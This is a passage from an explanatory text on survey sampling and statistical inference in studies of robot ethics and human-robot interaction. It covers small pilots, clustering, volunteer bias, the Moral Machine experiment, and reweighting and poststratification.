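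A sample of 24 people is realistic for a study of health-care robots. Esterwood and Robert (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Human and Robot Personality in Health Care*, examined 18 studies of people interacting with such robots. Fifteen of the studies had fewer than 50 participants, and without the three largest the mean was 23.8. An earlier version of the review, *Personality in Healthcare Human Robot Interaction (H-HRI)* (2020), reported 805 participants in total and a mean of 44.7 per study. The three largest studies therefore supplied more than half of all the participants, and including them nearly doubles the mean, which makes the typical study look larger than it was.

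Samples in a newer review are only a little larger. Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, found 11 projects that combined a robot's speech with touch. Eight reported laboratory studies with 26 to 67 people, and several of these studies included only students. Of the other three, one showed videos to 332 people online, one began with a pilot of four children, and one had not yet tested its robot with people.

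### Chance

If the 24 people were a random sample of the target population, the margin of error would measure how far chance could have moved the result. For a share p among n people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 24, the square root is 0.1 and the margin is almost 20 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 80%. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The pilot is therefore compatible with a population in which most people disapprove or one in which four out of five approve.

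The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. A margin of 10 points needs about 92 people, and a margin of 5 points needs about 370. Comparing two groups takes even more. If 12 people watch the robot knock and another 12 watch it enter without knocking, the margin for the difference between their approval rates is about 39 points, so even a gap between 60% and 35% could easily be due to chance.

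Small samples also distort which findings get published. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) cites a summary of a hundred years of social psychology in which the average effect was a correlation of 0.21. In a study of 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Such a study would detect a true correlation of 0.21 roughly one time in six, and when it did, its estimate would be at least about 0.40, nearly twice the true value. This exaggeration is called the winner's curse. The paper also cites a recommendation of about 250 people for a stable estimate of a correlation. With that many, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 is above 90%.

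Running many tests, such as the 21 comparisons between Germany and Japan, adds to the problem. Even if none of the effects exists, five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result.

Two small health-care studies probably missed an effect that a larger one found. Conti and colleagues, with 114 participants, found that extroverts accepted a robot more readily, while two other teams, with 17 and 11 participants, found no significant relationship. Esterwood and Robert suggest that only the larger study could detect a small effect. The thresholds for significance support this explanation, since a correlation must reach about 0.18 to be significant among 114 people, but 0.48 among 17 and 0.60 among 11. However, 84% of Conti and colleagues' participants were women, so the results may also differ because the studies sampled different kinds of people.

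#### Replication

Researchers can find out whether chance produced a result by repeating the study, preferably with more people. When psychologists repeated 100 published experiments, they reproduced the original finding in 39. Leichtmann and colleagues conclude that studies of how people respond to robots often have the same weaknesses as psychology experiments, including small samples and missing information. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a robot experiment whose statistically significant effect disappeared when researchers repeated it with a larger sample.

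Such repetitions are rare. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* attributes this largely to the robots, which vary widely and are often proprietary or expensive. A second laboratory may not have the first one's robot, and if it uses another, a different result could be due to the change of robot.

Two small studies with the same robot can reach different conclusions by chance. Howcroft and colleagues describe two Dutch experiments in which people watched frightening films beside a small humanoid robot called NAO. The robot spoke calming phrases to everyone and put a hand on some participants' shoulders. In the first experiment, with 39 people, touch had no significant benefit. In the second, with 67, it lowered their heart rate and made them feel closer to the robot. If touch had the same true effect in both experiments, equal to half a standard deviation, the first would detect it about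 a third of the time and the second about half the time. About half of all such pairs would then reach different conclusions. Familiarity may also explain the difference, because everyone in the second experiment had got to know the robot beforehand.

### Missing groups

A random sample of 24 will often contain nobody from a small group. If the group makes up 5% of the population, each person drawn has a 95% chance of being from outside it, so the chance that all 24 are is

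0.95²⁴ = 0.29

If a group makes up 5% of a population, a random sample of 24 people has a 29% chance of including none of its members and a 37% chance of including exactly one. Researchers would need 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the population has ten separate groups of this size, about three of them will be missing from a typical sample of 24, and the researchers may not notice which.

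Two or three members of a group are too few to estimate what its members think. Suppose three blind people take part and all three object to a robot that enters after knocking. By the standard exact method, the 95% confidence interval for the share of blind people who would object runs from 29% to 100%. The pilot of Huggable, a robot teddy bear for children in hospital, had two healthy children and two ill ones. The ill children touched and spoke to the bear more caringly, but with only two children in each group, the difference could be due to age, shyness or how they slept.

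For a margin of error of 10 percentage points within a group that makes up 5% of the population, researchers would need a random sample of more than 1,800 people. Recruiting about 90 members of the group directly is far cheaper. If the researchers then want a figure for the whole population, they have to give these extra participants less weight, so that the group counts only in proportion to its real share.

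A sample can also include many people from a group but draw them from only one kind of setting. Four of the studies that Esterwood and Robert reviewed had an average participant age of 65 or more, but several of these took place in rehabilitation centres or retirement communities. Someone who lives alone may want a robot to come straight in after a fall, because nobody else will, while a resident with a nurse down the corridor may prefer it to fetch the nurse. Recruiting more residents would still leave out people who live alone.

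### People at the same site

The margin of error also assumes that each participant's answer is independent of the others'. People in the same care home share staff and corridors and talk to each other about the robot, so their answers tend to be alike. The *intraclass correlation* measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation in answers that lies between sites. It is 0 when answers from the same site are no more alike than answers from different sites, and 1 when everyone at a site gives the same answer.

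With m people at each site and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. With 10 sites, 20 people at each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the effective sample size is 200 / 2.9, or about 69. The table shows other ways of distributing 200 people across sites, with the same correlation.

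| Sites | People at each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.9 | 69 |
| 2 | 100 | 10.9 | 18 |
| 1 | 200 | 20.9 | 10 |

At this correlation, a single site can never provide more information than 10 independently sampled people, however many the researchers recruit there. If all 24 people in the pilot come from one home, they provide about as much information as seven independently sampled people, and the interval around 60% runs from roughly 24% to 96%.

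The researchers would not find this out from their own data, because estimating the correlation requires measuring how much sites differ, and they have only one site. Their software would give an interval from 40% to 80%, which is right for this home but probably much too narrow for homes in general. If a thief walked into residents' rooms there last winter, most residents may now insist on a knock, and the researchers could not tell from their answers that this home is unusual.

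Likewise, a survey in two countries has only two cases for comparing countries, whether 50 or 50,000 people take part in each. It can measure the difference between those two countries precisely, but it can't show what causes the difference, because the countries also differ in housing, religion, wages, fire services and many other ways. Any of these would fit two cases perfectly. Linking judgements to something like individualism takes many countries, and the survey of everyday norms could test such an explanation because it covered 90 societies.

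Studying three countries is not much better for this purpose. *Innovative methods in social robot behavior generation* describes a field study by Hofstede and colleagues, who put robots in homes in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands and interviewed 90 people. Because the interviewees were older people and their caregivers, some may have been describing the same robot in the same home.

Asking one person repeated questions also creates clusters. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people chose which of two words better described a set of pictures. Two robots then announced their own choices, and participants could change theirs. Each person did this 21 times, for a total of 357 choices. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their choice about a quarter of the time. The researchers compared this rate with others using a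 test that treats every choice as independent. But two or three very compliant people could have made many of the changes, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

### Volunteers near the laboratory

All the calculations so far assume that researchers draw people, or at least sites, at random, which they rarely do. Pusceddu and colleagues invited their 17 participants in person, and all were students or researchers at Ghent University who worked in the building where the experiment ran. One of the two robots was supposed to seem aware of human values. People who work next to a robotics laboratory may know how such a robot is programmed, or know its programmer, and either could affect how they react when it disagrees with them.

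Volunteering has an effect even when the invitation goes to everyone. Suppose 20% of a town's residents are enthusiastic about robots, and that enthusiasts are four times as likely as other residents to answer a poster. Half of the volunteers will then be enthusiasts. If 90% of enthusiasts and 50% of the others approve of a robot that enters after knocking, the share who approve is

among volunteers: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

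in the town: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

More posters would bring more volunteers, but they would not close this 12-point gap, and the margin of error does not include it.

Readers need to know how participants were recruited to judge how serious the problem is. Cordero, Groechel and Matarić (2022), in *What and How Are We Reporting in HRI?*, checked 236 studies from the field's main conference between 2019 and 2021. In 139 of them (59%), the researchers did not report how they recruited participants. Half did not mention payment, which also influences who volunteers. Cordero and colleagues did not count "we recruited university students" as describing a recruitment method, because it leaves open whether the students saw a flyer, needed course credit or were taught by the experimenter.

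### Country, age or platform?

Selection causes another problem when researchers compare two groups they recruited differently. In the bathroom survey, Americans on average favoured barging in and Chinese participants slightly favoured knocking. The survey is a good example because Li and colleagues describe their samples in some detail.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 301 of 481 | 435 of 648 |
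| Mean age (SD) | 40.6 (11.6) | 30.9 (7.9) |
| Men | 49% | 36% |
| Platform | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Wjx |

Nationality is mixed up with everything else in this table, a problem statisticians call *confounding*. A difference that seems to come from being Chinese could instead be one between people of about 30 and people of about 40.

The Americans rated barging in higher by 0.79 points, and the share of men differed by about 13 percentage points. For gender alone to produce the gap in ratings, men and women would have to differ by 0.79 ÷ 0.128, or more than 6 points. That is impossible on a scale from 1 to 7, where the maximum difference is 6. Gender can therefore account for only a small part of the gap.

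Age is harder to rule out as an explanation. The mean ages differ by 9.7 years, so age alone would explain the whole gap between the countries if the rating rose by about 0.8 points per decade. An effect that large would be surprising, but an effect half that size would be less surprising and would still explain half the gap. Age can't plausibly explain the much larger gap of 2.55 points over whether the robot should keep quiet about a guest's allergy, because the rating would have to fall by 2.6 points per decade.

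Li and colleagues asked for age and gender, so the effects of both could be checked by comparing American and Chinese participants of the same age and gender, but the published comparisons use only country and the details of the scenario. No analysis of these answers can separate the effect of country from that of platform, because all the Americans came from Mechanical Turk and all the Chinese participants from Wjx. Everyone received one dollar for a 15-minute survey, which may have attracted people in different financial circumstances in the two countries. Translation is unlikely to explain the differences between the two groups' answers, because the researchers had the Chinese version translated back into English to check that the questions matched.

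Removing careless and incomplete answers cut the American sample by over a third and the Chinese one by just under a third. This was sensible, but the people who remained had the patience to read 15 scenarios and may not be typical of future robot owners.

The comparison of blame in Japan and the United States has the same weakness, since all the Japanese participants were students and the Americans came from Mechanical Turk. To separate the effect of country from the effect of recruitment, researchers could recruit both students and online workers in each country and check whether the difference between countries is the same in both groups.

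### A claim about what people prioritise

Conclusions about values often extend beyond the people sampled. In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, Ciupinska, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) had the humanoid robot iCub describe 30 domestic scenarios to participants. Each scenario included an action that violated privacy, freedom or a social norm to some degree, and participants said whether they agreed with it. They were most tolerant of violations of freedom and least tolerant of violations of social norms, with privacy in between. They also took longer to answer when the violation was more severe. The researchers say their most important result is that "people tend to prioritise social norms over other principles", and they want designers of value-aware AI to take this into account.

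The abstract does not report the number of participants, their country or how they were recruited, so readers cannot tell who "people" refers to. Someone designing care-home robots could easily assume the ranking holds for care-home residents.

The researchers repeated the study with a human in place of the robot and got the same order, which makes it less likely that chance or some oddity of iCub produced the ranking. But if the second group came from the same kind of people as the first, the agreement is little evidence about anyone else.

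The scenarios are also a sample. If the examples of broken norms happened to be more offensive than the examples of restricted freedom, participants would reject them more often even if they cared about both values equally. Comparing a robot that insults a dinner guest with one that suggests an earlier bedtime is not a fair test of norms against freedom. To show that people put norms first, researchers would need equally severe violations, or cases where respecting one value means violating another. The bathroom survey had cases where values conflicted, and the average American was willing to drop the norm of knocking for safety.

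*When I Choose for You* (Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025), from the same laboratory, shows how much the choice of scenarios can matter. In the study, 20 fluent speakers of Italian responded to 42 moral dilemmas generated with ChatGPT. In each, a person beside them asked "What should I do?", and the participant chose between following a rule and bringing about the best outcome. In the statistical model, the variance between dilemmas was almost seven times the variance between participants. Adding participants would do little to show whether the results hold for other dilemmas.

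The researchers sorted the dilemmas into seven categories and compared six of them with the seventh. Only the personal relationships category differed significantly, with more rule-based choices (p = 0.037). Six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 26% of the time. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval running from 1.2 times the odds to more than 200 times. Wiedemann and colleagues call their data preliminary and were still recruiting, but they write that the study establishes a baseline of human moral judgement. It is better described as a first look at how 20 people in Italy answered these particular questions.

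Pusceddu and colleagues describe the research with iCub more carefully. They write that "participants" accepted violations of social norms least, and that this may indicate which values matter most with a humanoid robot. From this small difference in wording, a designer can see that someone still has to ask the residents.

### What pilots are good for

Small pilots are still useful. Estimating a percentage requires a good sample, but one clear case proves that something can happen. If one participant, student or not, can't hear the robot's knock over the shower, the robot has a fault that somebody should fix.

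Small samples are also fairly good at finding common problems. If a problem affects a share q of users, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people runs into it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A small pilot can reveal common problems. Testing with 24 people has a 92% chance of revealing a problem that affects 10% of users, and testing with five has an 83% chance of revealing one that affects 30%. People who tried HuggieBot, a hugging robot that Howcroft and colleagues describe, disliked its slow arms and having to press a button to start a hug. The two studies had 32 and 16 participants, which was enough to show the engineers what to work on.

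Finding no problem is much weaker evidence. If the robot startles none of the 24 people, it could still startle up to about 12% of the population, because even at that rate, one in twenty random samples of 24 people would include nobody it startles. Across a million homes, that could mean well over a hundred thousand startled people.

Pilots are also the right way to test a procedure before spending money on a large study. Pusceddu and colleagues first showed 55 sets of pictures to 60 people online and kept the 21 for which both words seemed to fit, since a robot was unlikely to persuade anyone to change an obvious answer. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *RobotValues*, used a language model to check the quality of generated household scenes and found in a pilot that it gave at least 4 points out of 5 in more than 85% of cases. They switched to yes-or-no questions because the scale could not separate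 good scenes from bad ones. This pilot did not need a representative sample of people because the researchers were testing their own instrument.

A pilot can reveal objections that nobody had thought of, especially if participants can answer in their own words. In interviews with Hofstede and colleagues, people who had lived with a robot at home brought up dignity and a sense of connection as well as whether the robot worked. Laboratory research often overlooks such matters, according to the editorial that describes the study. A later survey can include these concerns as options and measure how common they are.

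Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) held focus groups for *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*. Pusceddu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their values, and so are not worried about it. Focus groups can show that some people had never considered the possibility, and how they reason once someone raises it. They can't show that most people are unaware of it, which would take a survey. Participants also hear each other's answers, so a group of eight provides closer to one independent observation than eight.

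For a pilot with 24 volunteers at one site, the limits look roughly like this.

| Claim | Can the pilot support it? |
|---|---|
| Someone objects to the robot entering after it knocks | Yes, one sincere objection is enough |
| The shower can drown out the knock | Yes, if it happened |
| Participants understood the questions | Yes, for people similar to them |
| Most of these 24 people approve | Yes |
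| Most people who will live with the robot approve | No |
| The knock startles fewer than one person in twenty | No, even if it startled nobody |
| Older people object more than younger people | Only as an idea to test |
| People object more in one country than in another | No |

A pilot is also a poor guide to how large the next study should be, although researchers often use it for this. Suppose the true correlation between age and approval is 0.21, and a pilot with 24 people finds a significant correlation of 0.40. A standard calculation based on 0.40 gives a sample size of about 47 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting the true correlation with the same probability would take about 176 people, and a study with 47 would miss it roughly 70% of the time. Researchers would do better to decide what size of difference would make them change the robot's behaviour, and recruit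 enough people to detect that.

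## Does a much larger sample solve the problem?

A company that found 24 volunteers too few could collect a million answers through a popular website. The usual formula would then give a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point. But as with the volunteers who answered a poster, this margin doesn't account for any link between people's views of robots and their decision to take part.

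### What a million volunteers are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of any sample average is the product of exactly three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the target population that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of opinions in the whole population. The other factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between whether people respond (1 if they do, 0 if they don't) and their opinions. If people who like the robot are more likely to respond, ρ is positive and the survey overstates approval. If responding has nothing to do with opinion, ρ is close to zero. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

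Take a country with 200 million adults, 60% of whom approve of a robot that knocks and then goes in. One million of them volunteer for the survey, so f is 0.005, and ρ happens to be 0.005 as well. The error is

0.005 × √(0.995 ÷ 0.005) × 0.49 = 0.035

The survey finds 63.5% approval, which is 3.5 points too high. That is about 36 times the margin of error the company would publish. The effective sample size is

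f ÷ [(1 − f) × ρ²] = 0.005 ÷ (0.995 × 0.000025) ≈ 200

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 arises if about 53 in every 10,000 people who approve take part, compared with 46 in every 10,000 who don't approve. Nobody at the company would notice such a small difference, and its statisticians couldn't calculate ρ from the answers, because ρ also depends on the people who didn't respond. Yet drawing a million people at random from 200 million would typically give a correlation of about 0.00007, some 70 times smaller.

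Even very high participation offers limited protection. If half the population answered and ρ were 0.05, the effective sample size would be only 400.

With the same correlation of 0.005, a million volunteers are also worth less in a larger population.

| Adults in the target population | Effective size of a million volunteers |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 4,444 |
| 200 million | 201 |
| 1.4 billion | 29 |

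Meng calls this pattern the Law of Large Populations. It depends on ρ staying the same as the population grows, which is not guaranteed. If people who approve are instead always 16% more likely to take part than people who don't, as in the example, the error is 3.5 points in all three countries, whether there are a million volunteers or ten thousand. On either assumption, the company's published margin of error would be far too small.

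Statisticians can calculate ρ after an election, because the result shows how everyone voted. Meng used a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. This means his supporters were slightly less likely to be counted. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would have been as accurate as a random sample of about 400. On average, the more voters a state had, the further Trump's actual share lay outside the usual confidence interval. Meng concluded that more data from a biased sample makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

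### Vaccination surveys that were 14 and 17 points off

Survey estimates of vaccination can also be checked, because health authorities count the people who receive a dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official figures for American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Delphi-Facebook, which recruited Facebook users, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each round, and a survey by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos had about 1,000.

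By May 2021, the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the Census Bureau's was 14 points too high, while the survey of 1,000 people stayed close to the official figures. Bradley and colleagues put the effective sample size of the Facebook survey below 10. When the true share is near 60%, a random sample of only about 8 people has a typical error of 17 points (0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.17² ≈ 8).

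The small survey did better because its organisers recruited people more carefully. A robot company could do the same, but it would find it harder to check whether it had succeeded, because there is no official count of how many people want a robot to knock. An error of 17 points could therefore go unnoticed until the robots were in people's homes.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known large collection of judgements about what a robot should do comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which concerns self-driving cars. Visitors to a website saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. The site opened in June 2016, eventually ran in ten languages, and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues counted more than 2.3 million participants, so each made about 17 decisions on average.

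In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and its path determined which group of one to five characters would live and which would die. The 20 possible characters included a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session had 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other twelve tested six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low social status, humans and pets, and more lives and fewer. Software also randomly varied whether saving a group required the car to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These combinations made about 26 million dilemmas possible, far more than an ordinary survey could explore.

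For each contrast, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other features of the dilemmas. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The gap for age was 49 percentage points, so people spared the younger characters about three times out of four. This preference conflicts with a 2017 rule from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which ruled out any distinction by age.

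The researchers then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 participants into three clusters by how similar their preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The clusters were similar when the analysis included only people who had relied on the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation probably did not create them.

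#### Who took part

The participants were people who came across the site and wanted to play. After each session they saw a summary of their choices next to those of other users and could share it on social media, which brought in more people, such as their friends. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is self-selected and suggest that it may be close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" interested in driverless cars. Those people may be the first to buy driverless cars, but the cars can also hit people outside that group.

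The optional survey on age, gender, education, income, politics and religion had 492,921 respondents, about a fifth of all participants. None of these characteristics made much difference to the preferences, and none reversed their direction. That is somewhat reassuring, because an excess of young men, for example, would not matter much if young men chose like everyone else. But all the respondents had chosen to play, and women who enjoy a game about car crashes may have more in common with men who enjoy it than with other women.

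Awad and colleagues also reweighted the answers to match known population shares and took the result as a sign that the data were reliable. As further support, they cited a correlation of 0.49, across 72 countries, between a country's distance from the United States in the game and its cultural distance in the World Values Survey. Chance is unlikely to produce such a correlation, so it is good evidence that the game picked up real differences between countries, but it doesn't show that 49 points is the right figure for the world's population. The researchers write that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

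The figure's error depends on ρ, which nobody knows. If ρ were 0.005 for some yes-or-no question, 2.3 million participants out of 7.5 billion people would give an effective sample size of about 12. On an evenly split question, a ρ of 0.005 would require people with one opinion to be 1.8 times as likely to play as people with the other, which does not seem far-fetched for a game that spread through social media.

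#### No option to treat people equally

Participants who thought a car should ignore age had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this missing option created much of the apparent wish for unequal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in samples roughly matched to each country's population. About half had to choose which group the car should kill. The rest could also choose a third option, to treat both groups equally.

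The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results. For example, 87.7% would have saved women rather than men. When participants could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except the one about saving more lives or fewer.

The third option did not mention killing, which might have made it more attractive. So in a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted it to spare people crossing legally. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered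 age, gender and status.

In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's researchers focused on the wording of the third option. They wrote that it would be equally accurate to say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They noted that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions when the wording changed between the first two studies.

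They also published new data from sliders that some visitors could set after their 13 decisions. Each feature had its own slider, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality, which fits the weak preferences in the main results. The sliders clearly contradicted the forced choices only on social status. People had tended to save executives over homeless people, but said the car should treat them equally.

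The sliders are a good answer to the complaint that participants couldn't ask for equality, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Each slider started near the position implied by the person's earlier forced choices, and people may not have moved it far. The answers also came from the same self-selected visitors. The results still disagree about age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment, while the slider users mostly favoured the young. Asking the same people both kinds of question, in random order, might settle this disagreement, but another 40 million forced choices would not.

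### Giving some raters more weight

If a sample has too many people of one kind, researchers can count each of them less, which is called *reweighting*. In the earlier example of a robot at a bathroom door, 66% of raters wanted it to knock, compared with 48% of the population, because too many of the raters came from group A. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the raters.

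| Group | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight | Want a knock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 75% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 3 | 30% |

Among 100 raters, the 80 from group A now count as 40 and the 20 from group B count as 60. The weighted result is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 30% = 48%, which is correct. A developer could apply the same weights in training, so that each answer from group B affects the reward model six times as much as one from group A.

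The correction makes the result less precise, because over half of it now depends on 20 people. If one of them misreads the question, the total moves by three points. Bradley and colleagues give a standard formula for this loss:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, which is 1 here. The weights of 0.5 and 3 differ from the mean by 0.5 and 2, so the variance is (80 × 0.5² + 20 × 2²) ÷ 100 = 1. CV² is therefore also 1, and the 100 raters count as 50. The margin of error grows from about 10 points to 14.

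With such a margin, the company still can't tell whether most people want the robot to knock. Narrowing the margin to 2 points, enough to distinguish 48% from a majority, would take about 4,800 raters in the same proportions. Recruiting a larger share of raters from group B would be cheaper.

#### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Simple weights stop working when there are many groups. Two genders, six age bands, four levels of education and 50 states make 2,400 combinations, or cells. A survey of 1,000 people leaves most of these cells empty, so they contain no responses to weight.

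*Multilevel regression with poststratification* deals with this in two steps. First, a statistical model predicts the answer in every cell from its characteristics. For a cell with few or no respondents, the model relies mostly on similar people elsewhere, such as people of the same age in other states. For a cell with many respondents, it relies mostly on their own answers. In the second step, *poststratification*, the researchers average the predictions, counting each cell by its population in the census:

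population estimate = sum of (people in cell × predicted share in cell) ÷ total population

A simplified calculation shows how much a cell's own answers affect its estimate. Suppose that 60% of people overall want a knock, and that the true share in each cell typically differs from this average by about 10 points. A single answer then has a variance of about 0.24, and the cells have a variance of 0.1² = 0.01. If a cell has four respondents, the model gives their result a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 0.24 ÷ 0.01), or one seventh. If all four want a knock, the raw result is 100%, but the estimate is 60% + 40% ÷ 7, or about 66%. With 240 respondents, the weight would be ten elevenths, and a raw result of 80% would give an estimate of about 78%.

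This caution makes sense for most cells, since four people who agree are weak evidence. It works less well for a small group that really is unusual. If the four respondents are deaf, and all object to a robot that enters after a knock they can't hear, a model that treats deafness like any other characteristic will pull its estimate of their view towards the views of hearing people.

#### Characteristics that nobody recorded

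Both methods assume that the people who answered think like the people in the same cell who didn't. Imagine that half of group B have looked after someone following a fall. Only 10% of these carers want the robot to knock, compared with 50% of the others, so the average for the group is still 30%. Carers have little time for surveys, however, and make up just a tenth of group B's raters. Among those raters, the share in favour of knocking is

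0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%

Reweighting the two groups then gives 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 46%, or about 58%. That is closer to the truth than the unweighted 69%, but it still gets the majority view wrong. Poststratification would have the same problem, because the census doesn't record who has picked a parent up off the floor.

The vaccination surveys failed in a similar way. Both large surveys reported weighted results. The Facebook survey's weights covered age and gender but not education or race. The Census Bureau also adjusted for education and race, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. People who answered were apparently more likely to have had the vaccine than other people of the same age, race and schooling. Trust in official institutions could explain this, since it might lead someone both to fill in a government questionnaire and to accept a vaccine. Interest in technology might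 similarly affect both who answers a survey about robots and how they answer it.

The effective sample size of 50 in the knocking example doesn't account for such errors. The formula measures only how much uneven weights reduce precision, so a weighted survey can have a fairly large effective sample size and still be badly wrong.

### What a skewed sample can still show

Random samples in dozens of countries are so expensive that, for many questions, only a skewed sample is available. In the survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, for example, students made up 70% of the average society's sample, and Eriksson and colleagues did not weight the answers. But they had also asked about three values that other surveys measure with nationally representative samples, and they compared each society's results with those from the other surveys.

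| Value | Societies compared | Correlation with representative surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | 73 | 0.73 |
| Gender equality | 70 | 0.74 |
| Belief in God | 74 | 0.85 |

If mostly young, educated people had given the same answers everywhere, these correlations would have been close to zero. Students' answers evidently reflect a good deal of their society's norms. Comparing students in two countries can therefore help show whether people in one country are stricter than people in the other.

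A ranking of societies based on the student-heavy samples will contain mistakes. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that about 76% of pairs of societies will be in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. For a correlation of 0.85, the figure is 82%. Most of the mistakes will be between societies with similar scores, so the data are more reliable for separating the strictest societies from the most permissive than for ranking similar ones.

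Correlations do not show how much any society approves of a behaviour. Suppose the true average ratings of some behaviour in three countries are −1, 0 and 1, and students everywhere are one point more permissive. The student averages are then 0, 1 and 2. They correlate perfectly with the true averages, but each is one point too high, and people in the first country seem neutral about something they dislike. A company that used these figures to decide whether a robot may play music on a bus would get the wrong answer in that country.

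Even the ranking is reliable only if the error is similar everywhere or small compared with the real differences. In March 2021 the large vaccination surveys overstated the national vaccination rate and ranked the American states poorly. By May their rankings had improved, although their national estimates were still far too high.

The check also covered values, not norms. How accurately a sample reflects belief in God is indirect evidence of how accurately it reflects views on laughing in a library. Eriksson and colleagues say that representative data on everyday norms would be a stronger test.

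### Recruiting more widely

Researchers can also try to include more kinds of people from the start, without trying to match the population exactly. For their Re³Culture dataset, described in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 150 people in each of four Asian communities: China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. To check that participants belonged to a community, the researchers considered a combination of facts, including nationality, language, family background and length of residence. They then sought a range of ages and genders, of regions in a country as large as China, and of ethnic groups in Singapore. They don't claim that each group's share of the sample exactly matches its share of the population.

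To test what happens when a study leaves people out, the researchers compared each community's full sample with smaller subsets of it. On a standard questionnaire about personal values, random subsets stayed fairly close to the full results. Subsets limited to one demographic group, such as a single age band or region, differed more. The average gap between demographic groups within a community was 0.306, nearly as large as the gap of 0.354 between communities. Interviewing only young people in Seoul could therefore give a picture of South Korea almost as inaccurate as interviewing people in another country.

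This test compares groups with the researchers' own full sample, so it shows how much the results depend on who is included, not whether the full sample is right. Some of the difference between groups must also be due to chance, because dividing 150 people by age or region leaves few in each group. But chance affects random subsets too, and their results stayed closer to those of the full sample.

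Yao and colleagues also found that the same participants gave somewhat different answers when asked about their own values and when asked what their community expects. A developer has to decide which of the two a robot should follow, since a guest may not mind a robot that interrupts dinner but know that the host's family would. Participants' general values also did little to predict their judgements about particular situations. When participants ranked a pair of values in a concrete case, the order matched their earlier questionnaire answers only about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. This tested individuals rather than national averages, but it is another reason not to assume that a sample that accurately reflects a population's values also reflects its norms.

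#### Different people, similar options

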